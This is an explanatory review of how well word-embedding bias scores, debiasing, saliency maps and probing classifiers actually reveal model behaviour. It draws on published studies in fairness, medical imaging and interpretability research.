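A better method is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan published in 2017. They adapted it from the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people respond to pairings of words or ideas. As *Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019) describes it, WEAT consists of ten tests with four sets of words each. Two are target sets, such as men's names (X) and women's names (Y), and two are attribute sets, such as career words (A)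 and family words (B). Each name w gets a score,

s(w) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B,

and the effect size is

(average of s over X − average of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over all the names).

Suppose men's names have an average cosine of 0.25 with career words and 0.15 with family words, for a score of 0.10. Women's names have averages of 0.15 and 0.22, for a score of −0.07. The gap is 0.17, and if the standard deviation is 0.10, the effect size is 1.7. To see whether chance could explain the gap, the researcher shuffles the names between the two sets many times and counts how often the new gap is at least as large.

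The test has no rule that forces a stereotyped result. An embedding would score zero if men's and women's names were equally close to career words and equally close to family words. Using many words also reduces the effect of oddities in any one of them, such as "man" also being a verb.

Caliskan and colleagues found substantial biases with this test. *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* (Du, Fang and Nguyen, 2021) summarises their finding that two widely used kinds of embedding associated career words more with men's names than with women's, and pleasant words more with European-American names than with African-American ones. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) says the embeddings consistently replicated biases that psychologists had measured in people. Caliskan and colleagues also found that the gender associations of occupations correlated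 with labour-force data. Some of what the test measures therefore reflects who does which jobs, though a system that uses the embeddings could still treat people unfairly because of those associations.

Bolukbasi and colleagues had good evidence, apart from the analogies, that the embedding associated homemaking with women, and that alone would have been enough to justify concern. They measured where occupations fell on a line between "he" and "she", and "homemaker" was the closest to "she", followed by "nurse" and "receptionist". The positions correlated with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each job was (a correlation of 0.51). A second embedding, trained by another method on web pages, put the occupations in much the same order (a correlation of 0.81).

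Association scores also have limits. Du and colleagues trained 32 copies of each embedding from different random starting points and found that gender bias scores mostly stayed the same. But the results from three popular formulas for the score were generally inconsistent with one another. A bias score is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which words and formula produced it.

### Did "debiasing" remove the bias?

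Bolukbasi and colleagues also offered a remedy, and people overread that as well. Their main method, hard debiasing, starts with ten pairs such as "she" and "he", and finds the single direction, g, that best accounts for the differences within the pairs. For each word that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", it subtracts the part of the vector that lies along that direction,

w′ = w − (w · g) g,

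and rescales the result to its original length. It then adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word is equally close to both.

By the researchers' own measure, debiasing worked. They had the embedding generate 150 analogies for "she" and "he", and 19% of these were judged stereotyped by at least five of ten crowd workers. After debiasing, the figure was 6%. The answer to "he is to doctor as she is to …" changed from "nurse" to "physician". According to the abstract, the new embeddings can be used "without amplifying gender bias", and Zou told readers of the World Economic Forum article that the method "removes the biased stereotypes".

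In their paper, Bolukbasi and colleagues were more cautious about indirect bias, meaning associations between neutral words that arise from gender, such as the one between "receptionist" and "softball". They wrote that they had no ground truth for these effects, so it was hard to quantify how well their method dealt with them. They could report only promising examples.

Gonen and Goldberg showed that this gap was serious. Hard debiasing changes how close a word is to "he" and "she", but has little effect on how close neutral words are to each other. Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" have a cosine of 0.60, and each has a component of 0.3 along the gender direction. Removing those components subtracts 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and rescaling the vectors gives a cosine of 0.51/0.91, or about 0.56. "Nurse" is still close to "receptionist" and to other jobs that people associate with women.

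To measure how much gender association remained after debiasing, Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male and 500 most female words in the original embedding, leaving out words that are gendered by definition. They used a program to sort the debiased vectors for these words into two groups, without giving it any gender labels. The groups matched the original gender associations with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 debiased words. It correctly predicted the original association for 89% of 4,000 other words, compared with 98% before debiasing.

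Some of that recoverable information reflects the meanings of words rather than prejudice, since the most female words included "bra" and "breastfeeding". But hard debiasing, though it removed bias by one measure, left much of it in place. When Gonen and Goldberg ran association tests on the debiased embedding, men's and women's names still differed significantly in how close they were to career and family words. Software that screens CVs could learn from such patterns even if it never used the words "he" and "she".

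### Do bias scores predict how an application behaves?

Developers care about embeddings mostly because of the systems they build with them. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) point out that debiasing research assumed embeddings with a lower bias score would make those systems fairer. They knew of no study confirming this.

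They tested the assumption by training embeddings and then altering them to make them more or less biased. For each version, they calculated WEAT scores and built a working system. Some systems did coreference resolution, which means working out whom a pronoun such as "she" refers to, and others detected hate speech in English or Spanish tweets. They counted a system as biased if it performed better for one group than another, for example if it linked "she" to a nurse more reliably than to a farmer.

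WEAT scores had no consistent relationship with the systems' behaviour across the conditions. The correlation was moderate and positive for coreference with word2vec, but absent or negative in most other conditions. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advised developers to test the application directly. They still consider WEAT a good tool for describing bias in human texts, which is close to its original purpose. Researchers had later turned it into a predictor of bias in models "via a somewhat muddy logical journey".

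A re-analysis by Katô and Miyao (2024), *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, found that part of the problem was a mismatch between the tests. The coreference test was about occupations, while one of the WEAT word lists used to predict its results was about mathematics and the arts. When they replaced the standard lists with the occupations and pronouns from the coreference test, the correlations across 45 embeddings rose from between −0.22 and 0.11 to between 0.83 and 0.91. For hate speech, matching the words did not help much, and the correlations stayed between −0.23 and 0.33.

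So, at least for coreference, a bias score can predict an application's behaviour when it measures the same bias. The high correlations may overstate how well it does so, because Katô and Miyao had deliberately altered their embeddings using those same occupations and similar words. The correlations may be weaker for embeddings that differ for ordinary reasons. Katô and Miyao also warned against using WEAT in place of the coreference test. Even an embedding with a WEAT score of zero could produce a system whose accuracy score was about 0.1 higher for stereotyped sentences than for the rest.

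### The Financial Conduct Authority's pilot

Dwyer and colleagues tried several of these methods for the FCA because financial firms use embeddings in chatbots and document search. They tested six open-source embeddings for bias related to gender, ethnicity, age, disability, region and socioeconomic background. They ran four tests before and after hard debiasing: analogies, WEAT, closeness to a "bias direction" like the one between "he" and "she", and a classifier like Gonen and Goldberg's.

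The results did not favour debiasing. The classifier could still recover a word's original association at least 77% of the time for every embedding and characteristic, compared with about 50% for guessing. Biased and nonsensical analogies both became more common in all six embeddings. For word2vec, the number of biased analogies rose from 19 to 30 out of 95 questions. The analogy counts are the weakest evidence, because the researchers judged the answers themselves and the note does not state whether the program could return words from the question.

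The WEAT results are harder to interpret than the note suggests. Its non-technical summary illustrates the test with the stereotype of "men being linked to work and women to family", but the results section reports no significant evidence of that stereotype in any of the embeddings. Dwyer and colleagues suspected their use of words such as "he" and "she" instead of names was the reason they failed to reproduce the original finding.

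The figures in the appendix suggest another explanation. For word2vec, the effect size was −0.57 with a p-value of 0.996, meaning that nearly every random shuffle of the words gave a higher score. That is a strong association with a minus sign. Two other embeddings, GloVe and spaCy, had similar figures. The appendix lists women's words before men's and work words before family words. If the program used that order, a negative score indicates the expected stereotype, and a test that looked only for positive scores would have missed it. The main text puts men's words first. If the program used that order instead, the three embeddings linked women with work and men with family. That seems less likely, but the figures don't show that the association was absent in either case.

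Dwyer and colleagues stated many of the pilot's limits. They described the note as research to encourage debate, not as guidance or a statement of what the FCA expects from firms. They acknowledged that their word lists were imperfect and reduced each characteristic to two categories, and that words such as "north" and "south" pick up meanings from around the world that are unrelated to British regions. Three of the embeddings came from language models designed to process words in context, not single words. The researchers also found that no single measure fully captured bias. They did not test whether a biased embedding leads a chatbot to give some customers worse answers, and recommended that future research do so.

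## Does a saliency map show why a model decided?

A saliency map measures how sensitive a model's output is to small changes in a single input, such as one patient's chest X-ray. That sensitivity can be very different from the reason for the output, and some popular maps hardly depend on the model at all. Doctors and regulators have hoped to use the maps to check a model's reasoning. The maps do seem better suited to explaining a single output than bias scores, which describe a whole embedding.

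### Gradient saliency

The simplest map uses the gradient. For each pixel x<sub>j</sub>, the program calculates how fast the model's score S would change if that pixel became slightly brighter,

map<sub>j</sub> = ∂S/∂x<sub>j</sub>,

and colours the pixel according to the size of the result.

Suppose a very small model scores X-rays for pneumonia using only two inputs. L is the cloudiness of the left lung, and M is the brightness of a metal marker that one hospital puts in the corner of its X-rays. The score is their sum, capped at 1:

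S = min(1, L + M).

| Patient | L | M | Score | Gradient for L | Gradient for M | Score without the marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

For patient A, the map colours the lung and the marker equally, although the marker supplied three-quarters of the score. For patient B, the map is blank, because the sum stays above the cap when either input changes slightly. Both maps correctly show the effect of tiny changes, but neither shows that the model treats a hospital's marker as a sign of disease, or why it learned to do so, for example because that hospital admits sicker patients.

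A method called Integrated Gradients avoids the blank map. It starts from a baseline, often an all-black image, and moves in small steps towards the real one. It averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies that average by the pixel's total change. For patient B, the sum reaches the cap 77% of the way along, so the lung gets 0.7 × 0.77 = 0.54 and the marker gets 0.6 × 0.77 = 0.46. These add up to the score of 1 and are more informative than two zeros. But a doctor might assume from them that a cloudier lung would raise the score, which is already at its maximum.

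### Grad-CAM

Gradient maps of real images tend to look speckled. Grad-CAM, which is common in medical imaging, produces smooth patches of colour instead. It uses the last convolutional layer of an image network, which holds a set of coarse grids known as feature maps. Each cell of a grid records how strongly some visual pattern appears in that part of the image. The program then takes three steps:

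1. For each grid A<sup>k</sup>, it averages the gradient of the score over all Z cells to get a weight, α<sub>k</sub> = (1/Z) Σ<sub>ij</sub> ∂S/∂A<sup>k</sup><sub>ij</sub>.
2. It multiplies each grid by its weight and adds the grids together.
3. It replaces negative totals with zero and stretches the result over the original image.

Suppose one grid responds to cloudy texture and has a weight of 0.5, and another responds to ribs and has a weight of −0.3. In a cell where the first grid has a value of 2 and the second has a value of 1, the total is 0.5 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.7, so the cell is highlighted on the map. In a cell where the values are 0 and 1, the total is −0.3, which the map shows as zero. By this calculation the second cell counted against pneumonia, but on the map it looks the same as a cell with no effect.

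### Maps that ignore the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reports a control test of several saliency methods. The test replaces a trained image network's weights with random numbers, one block of layers at a time, from output to input. If a method's map stays the same after the weights are replaced, the method cannot help anyone find out what the trained network learned.

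The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed as the weights did. Guided backpropagation failed, because its maps did not change however much of the network the researchers randomised. This method calculates a gradient but discards negative values at certain points on the way back through the network, which gives a much crisper picture. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, failed in the same way.

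Randomizing the network's top layers scrambled the positive and negative values in the Integrated Gradients map almost immediately, but people could still make out the bird in the photograph after several blocks had been randomized. The method multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the image remains visible in the map. Someone judging by eye could easily have accepted a map from a broken network.

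In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images and trained networks to memorise them. Maps from the plain gradient changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence, even though the network had learned no real connection between digits and labels. The researchers compared the test to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. If a map stayed the same afterwards, it could not have explained how the scans related to the correct diagnoses.

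They also ran an edge detector, a program that outlines sharp transitions in an image without using a trained model. Its pictures looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps. People often expect a model to use an object's edges, so an outline of a bird can be mistaken for an explanation of why the model answered "bird".

### The dispute over the test

Adebayo and colleagues offered their work as a step towards better evaluation, "rather than a verdict on existing methods". But Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) complained in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that people often overestimated the randomization test and treated it as the sole criterion for choosing or discarding a method.

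One objection is that the choice of images can determine the result. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a picture of a single handwritten digit has nothing to highlight except the digit. An untrained network and a trained one could both yield a map of the digit, and both maps could be right. So they built tasks where the correct map was known in advance. In one, they paired photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the espresso. On this task, guided backpropagation, like the plain gradient, highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the untrained one.

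Their evidence consists of example maps from simple tasks, but it shows that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. It does not show that the method is reliable on ordinary images, where the user has no correct map to compare with. Yona and Greenfeld also concluded that the test may be so easy to pass that it cannot separate good methods from bad ones.

Binder and colleagues showed that a method could get an excellent score on this test without using the model at all. The test gives high scores to maps that change when the weights change, and a map of random dots changes every time. Noisy methods therefore have an advantage over clean ones. When Binder and colleagues instead blurred parts of each image and measured the effect on the model's output, guided backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients.

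They also argued that a faithful map should partly survive when only the top layers are random. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot either, so the lake should stay blank on the map. This is a good reason not to rank methods by how much their maps change, but it does not justify guided backpropagation giving the same map when every layer was random.

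Researchers still use the test, and some read too much into a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised the weights of a new image model, found little similarity between the old and new maps, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". Maps of random dots would also have shown little similarity. Passing the test is therefore very weak evidence that a map is right, though a failure is still a good reason not to use a method for debugging on similar images.

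### What the impossibility results rule out

Saliency maps have some limits that better engineering cannot remove. They belong to a family called feature attribution methods, which give each input a number for its contribution to an output. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods with two properties that many people find reassuring, completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the contributions add up to the difference between the model's output for a given case and its average output for a baseline. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate effects, each input's contribution depends only on its own effect. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method that averages the effect of adding an input over many combinations of the others.

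Completeness can mislead even when a model has only one input. Suppose two models predict a patient's risk from age alone, and the baseline is a 50-year-old. The first gives a risk of 0.3 at every age. The second gives 0.3 at 50, 0.1 at 65 and 0.3 again at 80, where the risk is rising steeply. For an 80-year-old patient, completeness requires the contribution of age to be 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 in both models, even though the first ignores age and the second is highly sensitive to it.

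Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such pairs exist for whatever local behaviour a user wants to tell apart, as long as the models are moderately flexible, as neural networks are. Take any rule for deciding from the contributions alone whether a model responds to a small change in an input. In the worst case, the rule satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

where sensitivity is the chance of detecting a response that exists and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting that there is none. A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, which is already as good as the formula allows.

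The theorem means that a positive contribution does not guarantee that raising the input would raise the score, and that a contribution of zero does not guarantee that the input is irrelevant. People do make such inferences. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of entry rules for cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival. Those rules may have had no effect, but the values near zero do not establish that.

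A worst case might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better or worse than random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods, including the gradient, sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method was about as accurate as guessing. The image test was harsh because it scored individual pixels, while people read maps by region.

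Despite the theorem, the gradient is reliable for small enough changes, and most methods work on models that are simple weighted sums. Users can also change the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, if the output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect a meaningful effect from a ten-pixel watermark on an X-ray more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

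*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit. When inputs are correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For example, weight and waist size carry much the same information, so two equally accurate models may depend on different ones. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then change from one model to the other. A ranking that stays the same must be wrong about at least one of them, and a ranking that declares a tie is incomplete. Analysts can still describe one particular model, but the order may change when the developer retrains it.

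### Do the maps find what radiologists find?

Medical researchers have mostly asked the more practical question of whether the coloured area covers the disease. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes one such study, led by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard, Matthew Lungren of Stanford and Adriel Saporta of New York University. It compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on ten conditions that doctors commonly diagnose from chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined the abnormalities on 668 test X-rays. Three others then marked the same abnormalities, so the researchers could see how closely experts agree.

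The researchers scored each map on overlap and hit rate. Overlap is the area inside both the map's and the radiologists' outlines, divided by the area inside either. The hit rate is how often the map's brightest point falls inside the radiologists' outline. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but on average its overlap was 24% lower than that of the second group of radiologists, and its hit rate was 29% lower. For lung lesions, the gaps were 76% and 66%. The maps did worst on small abnormalities and complicated shapes, possibly because the program stretched Grad-CAM's 14-by-14 grid over an image about 2,000 pixels wide.

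Accurate diagnosis did not guarantee an accurate map. The model detected support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, very accurately, but the brightest point on the map fell on the device only 36% of the time. Harvard Medical School told general readers that heat maps "consistently underperformed" compared with radiologists. This fairly summarizes the averages, but the maps had significantly better overlap than the radiologists for two of the ten conditions, atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid).

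Neither measure shows whether a map is faithful to the model. If a map highlights the wrong part of the image, the method may have failed, or the model may really be using that part. The researchers pointed out that their results could not distinguish between these explanations. A hospital that uses maps to catch bad models might therefore reject a good model because of a bad map.

### Can clinicians use a map to catch a faulty model?

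Regulators hoped that a saliency map would show why a model decided. The US Food and Drug Administration asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review the reasoning, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

*Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) presents recommendations from a group of clinicians, regulators and data scientists convened by the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. The recommendations are not official guidance. The paper calls explanation methods crucial for the safety and trustworthiness of medical AI. It also recommends training for users, and warns that clinicians in a pilot study relied too much on the AI's suggestions, although explanations increased their accuracy overall.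 But the models in the group's workshops predicted heart attacks from 22 variables, such as age and smoking, for 10,000 synthetic patients, so the work provides little evidence about saliency maps of X-rays.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested the American hope in an experiment published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2023. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from case notes and chest X-rays. The participants saw some cases without AI and others with a model's predictions, and half of them, chosen at random, also saw heat maps. Some of the models were reasonably accurate. The researchers had deliberately biased others, for instance by making a model predict pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over.

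| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73% without AI |
|---|---|
| Accurate model, no map | +2.9 points |
| Accurate model with map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no map | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with map | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, the map recovered about two percentage points of the lost accuracy, a difference small enough to be chance, though the margin of error allows for a benefit of up to seven points. The maps did not give clinicians the protection that regulators wanted. According to the University of Michigan, the map for the age-biased model highlighted irrelevant features outside the lungs, such as bone density, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. Errors in the maps were therefore not the only problem. Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

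*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared saliency maps with written explanations. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each assessed 80 X-rays with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The advice came with no explanation for 20 X-rays, a Grad-CAM map for 20, a sentence or two of text for 20, and both a map and text for 20. Three radiologists rated how much medically correct information each explanation contained.

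Averaged over all cases, no type of explanation made a significant difference. But when the AI was wrong, participants given only text were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those given only maps, because they agreed with the AI too readily. Participants still liked text best and maps least. They also guessed that the AI with maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the same classifier produced all the advice.

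The maps helped when their quality matched that of the advice. When it did not, accuracy was 4.9 points lower than with no explanation. A poor map could alert a doctor to a wrong diagnosis, but a medically sensible map could make a wrong diagnosis more convincing. A doctor cannot know in advance whether the map and the advice match in quality, since that would require knowing whether the diagnosis is right. Combining maps with text worked best when the explanation and the advice were both good or both bad.

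Kayser and colleagues chose Grad-CAM partly because the chest X-ray comparison had found it the most accurate method for medical imaging. That comparison measured how well maps located disease. Although this was good reason to expect medically plausible maps, it was only weak evidence that the maps would be faithful to how the model decided.

Maps may also add little when the AI is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans first without AI, then with its predictions, and then with saliency maps as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions and to 88.5% with the maps, but the second gain was not significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight was a survey in which 97 clinicians rated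 Grad-CAM highly for trust and understandability. Such ratings are poor evidence that an explanation improves decisions, given how much Kayser's participants liked the text that misled them.

### False hope or a useful check?

In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued that current explanation methods offer false hope to clinicians deciding about individual patients. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) summarise this argument in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* before replying to it. Explanations can help people study a model's behaviour across many cases, but a clinician with one case often cannot tell whether the explanation is sensible, and falls back on intuition.

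Cinà and colleagues largely accept the criticism for images. When a map highlights the shape of a kidney, the doctor sees a kidney, but the model may be responding to something else in the same place. They think the criticism is much weaker for health records, where each input has a clear meaning. If an explanation highlights a patient's body mass index and blood glucose, a doctor can judge whether those are reasonable grounds for a prediction.

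That is an advantage over pixels, but the mathematical limits remain. A high contribution from glucose does not establish that lowering the patient's glucose would lower the score. Because body mass index and glucose tend to rise together, another equally accurate model might rank them in the opposite order.

Cinà and colleagues respond to the wider complaint that people misuse explanations by comparing explanations to p-values. Researchers often misuse p-values too, they argue, but nobody takes that as a reason to give up significance testing. They recommend training users properly. The comparison is limited because statisticians agree on what a correctly used p-value means, and there is no such standard for a correct explanation. Cinà and colleagues accept that this is a barrier.

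Other critics say that medicine should care whether a tool works in trials, not whether anyone can explain it. Cinà and colleagues answer that hospitals can ask for both. They would also choose a simple, readable model over an opaque one whenever possible, and Alattal and colleagues would do so when the two perform equally well. A simple model need not perform much worse. In the UK group's heart-attack example, logistic regression, the simplest model, ranked a patient who had a heart attack above one who did not 90% of the time, compared with 80% for the neural network. A random forest, which is harder to read than logistic regression, did best at 96%.

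The case for explanations is stronger when developers use them to look for faults before a trial. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large set of hospital records. Closer inspection showed that one of its strong predictors was a visit from a priest. The model could have become unreliable at any hospital where priests visited at different times, and an accuracy score from the original hospital would not have shown this.

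Saliency maps could help developers decide what to test in an image model. A clinician may not know how to interpret highlighted bones on one X-ray, but a developer who sees them on hundreds has good reason to suspect that the model is using age. The developer can then alter the bones in the test images without changing the lungs and see whether the predictions change.

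## Does a successful probe show what a model knows?

A probe is a separate classifier that researchers train to find information in a model's activations, using labels they supply. Its success may partly reflect what the probe itself learned from those labels, and the model may not use the information the probe found. These limits apply even though examining activations might seem a more direct way to learn what a model knows than highlighting parts of its input.

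### How researchers train and score a probe

Suppose a team wants to know whether a language model distinguishes nouns from verbs. The team needs sentences in which people have already marked the nouns and verbs. It then takes three steps:

1. It runs the sentences through the model, without changing the model's weights, and records the activations h at one layer for each marked word.
2. It trains the probe to predict "noun" or "verb" from h on most of the sentences.
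3. It scores the probe on the remaining sentences.

The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates a weighted sum,

score = w · h + b,

and answers "verb" if the score is positive. Training adjusts w and b to reduce errors, and w ends up as a direction in the space of activations. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe is a small neural network that can pick up more complicated patterns. When the target is a quantity such as a date, researchers usually report R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for.

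A probe's accuracy score means little on its own. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. Researchers have compared such scores with the score from always guessing the most common label, with probes on randomised networks, and with human performance.

### Decodable, usable or used

Information is decodable if some classifier can recover it from the model's activations. It is in a usable form if the model's later layers could extract it with a simple operation, such as a weighted sum. The model uses the information if changing it would change the output, and this is a stronger claim than the first two.

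Researchers have often failed to distinguish these claims. Belinkov found that they took good scores to show the "quality", "readability" or "extractability" of information, often without defining these terms. According to Belinkov, early work also largely assumed that the model used the information a probe detected. The best probe depends on the claim. Some researchers recommend the most complex probe available, which makes sense for estimating how much information is present. Success with a simple probe is better evidence that the information is in a usable form.

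Suppose the team's MLP probe tells nouns from verbs with 95% accuracy. As a control, the team tosses a coin for every word in the vocabulary, so that "river" might always be a 1 and "swim" always a 0. A new probe trained on these labels scores 92%. The model cannot have learned the coin tosses, so the probe must have identified individual words and memorised a label for each. The first probe could have done much the same with nouns and verbs. The noun-verb distinction can be decoded, but a three-point gap is weak evidence that the model itself sorts words this way.

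The team then trains a linear probe and removes each activation's component along the probe's direction, much as hard debiasing does with the gender direction in word embeddings. If the activation h is (3, 4) and the probe's direction w is (1, 0), this leaves (0, 4), and the probe can no longer tell the words apart. The team passes the altered activations through the rest of the model and the output does not change, so the team has no evidence that the model uses this direction.

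If removing the direction that a probe uses to separate nouns from verbs leaves the model's output unchanged, that does not prove the model ignores the difference. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, that the model may hold the same information elsewhere or reach the same output by another route. A new probe might still find nouns and verbs in what remains. *Refit the Probe* (2026) is subtitled "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". Ablation means removing part of a network or its activations. In one task in that study, the real probes were almost 100% accurate and the control probes were at chance. Such a result makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for the probes' accuracy, but it is not evidence that the model uses the information they detect.

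### The early warnings

The coin-toss test is a simple version of the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They probed ELMo, an early language model, for 45 parts of speech, then probed it again after assigning each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 at random. They called the gap between the probe's scores on the real and random labels selectivity.

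| Probe | Accuracy on real labels | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate, but the large MLP's score is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may have scored higher only because individual words are easier to identify there.

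Low selectivity does not prove that a probe's accuracy comes entirely from what the probe itself learned. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that activations cannot contain the information needed for a control task. A random label that depends only on the word is easy to recover from activations that identify the word. In that study, a new probing method learned random labels with 74% accuracy, which made it look the least selective, although other tests had suggested the opposite. A control score is therefore a useful warning but a poor measure of how much the probe contributed.

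A network may encode information that does not help it with its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of these networks only on past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one such network with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. The probe could not have done this by memorising verbs, because its training and test sentences used different ones.

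Much of the information came from the ready-made word embeddings that the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, probe accuracy fell to about 63%, but it was again nearly the same whether or not the task needed tense. They also trained networks on strings of letters in which the letter "c" appeared at random and was irrelevant to the task, and probes could still detect it well above chance. They did not test transformers, the design behind today's language models, but their results are enough to refute the general inference that a network needs whatever information a probe can decode from it.

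In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested directly whether BERT uses the information a probe finds. They trained a linear probe on BERT's last layer, removed the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this with new probes until none did noticeably better than guessing the most common label. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word, and compared this with how often it did so after they removed the same number of random directions instead.

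| Information removed | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | Word prediction after | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a word starts a phrase | 85% | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92% | 94% | 62% | 90% |
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76% | 94% | 7% | 12% |

A probe could find the starts of phrases, but BERT predicted words just as well without that information. Removing part-of-speech information hurt its predictions far more than removing random directions did, which is good evidence that BERT uses it. The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret, because the procedure removed 738 directions and removing that many at random did almost as much harm.

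The result for phrases is also too narrow to show that BERT does not use phrase boundaries. In that test, BERT could see the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start cut accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions cut it to 57.5%. They also suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

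Belinkov concluded that absolute claims about the quality of a model's representations are hard to justify. With good controls, researchers can make relative claims, for instance that a property is easier to extract from one layer than from another.

### Does a language model contain a map of the world?

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran news headlines and the names of places, historical figures and artworks through Llama 2, a family of language models. They trained linear probes to predict each item's coordinates or date. For the largest model, the probes had an R² of 0.91 on 39,585 places around the world, but only 0.36 on places within New York City. They concluded that language models "possess basic ingredients of a world model", meaning a coherent internal model of what the training text describes.

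"Language Models Represent Space and Time" states two limits on its findings. Success at prediction "does not imply that the model actually uses these representations", and the representations "do not constitute a dynamic causal world model in their own right". The paper also explains how the map of places could come from the probe rather than the model. If the activations recorded only which country a place is in, the probe could learn each country's coordinates from the labels and put every place at the centre of its country.

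To check this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probe's training. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Random guessing would score 0.5. Leaving countries out raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe tended to put places in the missing countries in the right direction relative to other places, but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model had learned the underlying features. They also altered the activity of individual neurons, and called the results strong evidence that the model uses the features.

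Some of the overstatement began with Gurnee and Tegmark themselves. They caution that the representations they found are not a world model in their own right, but the caption to their first figure, in which the probe's predictions form a map, is "Spatial and temporal world models of Llama-2-70b". *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether AI systems lie, goes further. It cites their place and time results, along with work on a board-game model, as evidence that language models form internal "world models", which "could be considered a source of beliefs in a meaningful sense". It acknowledges that attributing beliefs to models is disputed, and it checks separately whether models answer consistently, but it does not repeat Gurnee and Tegmark's caveat.

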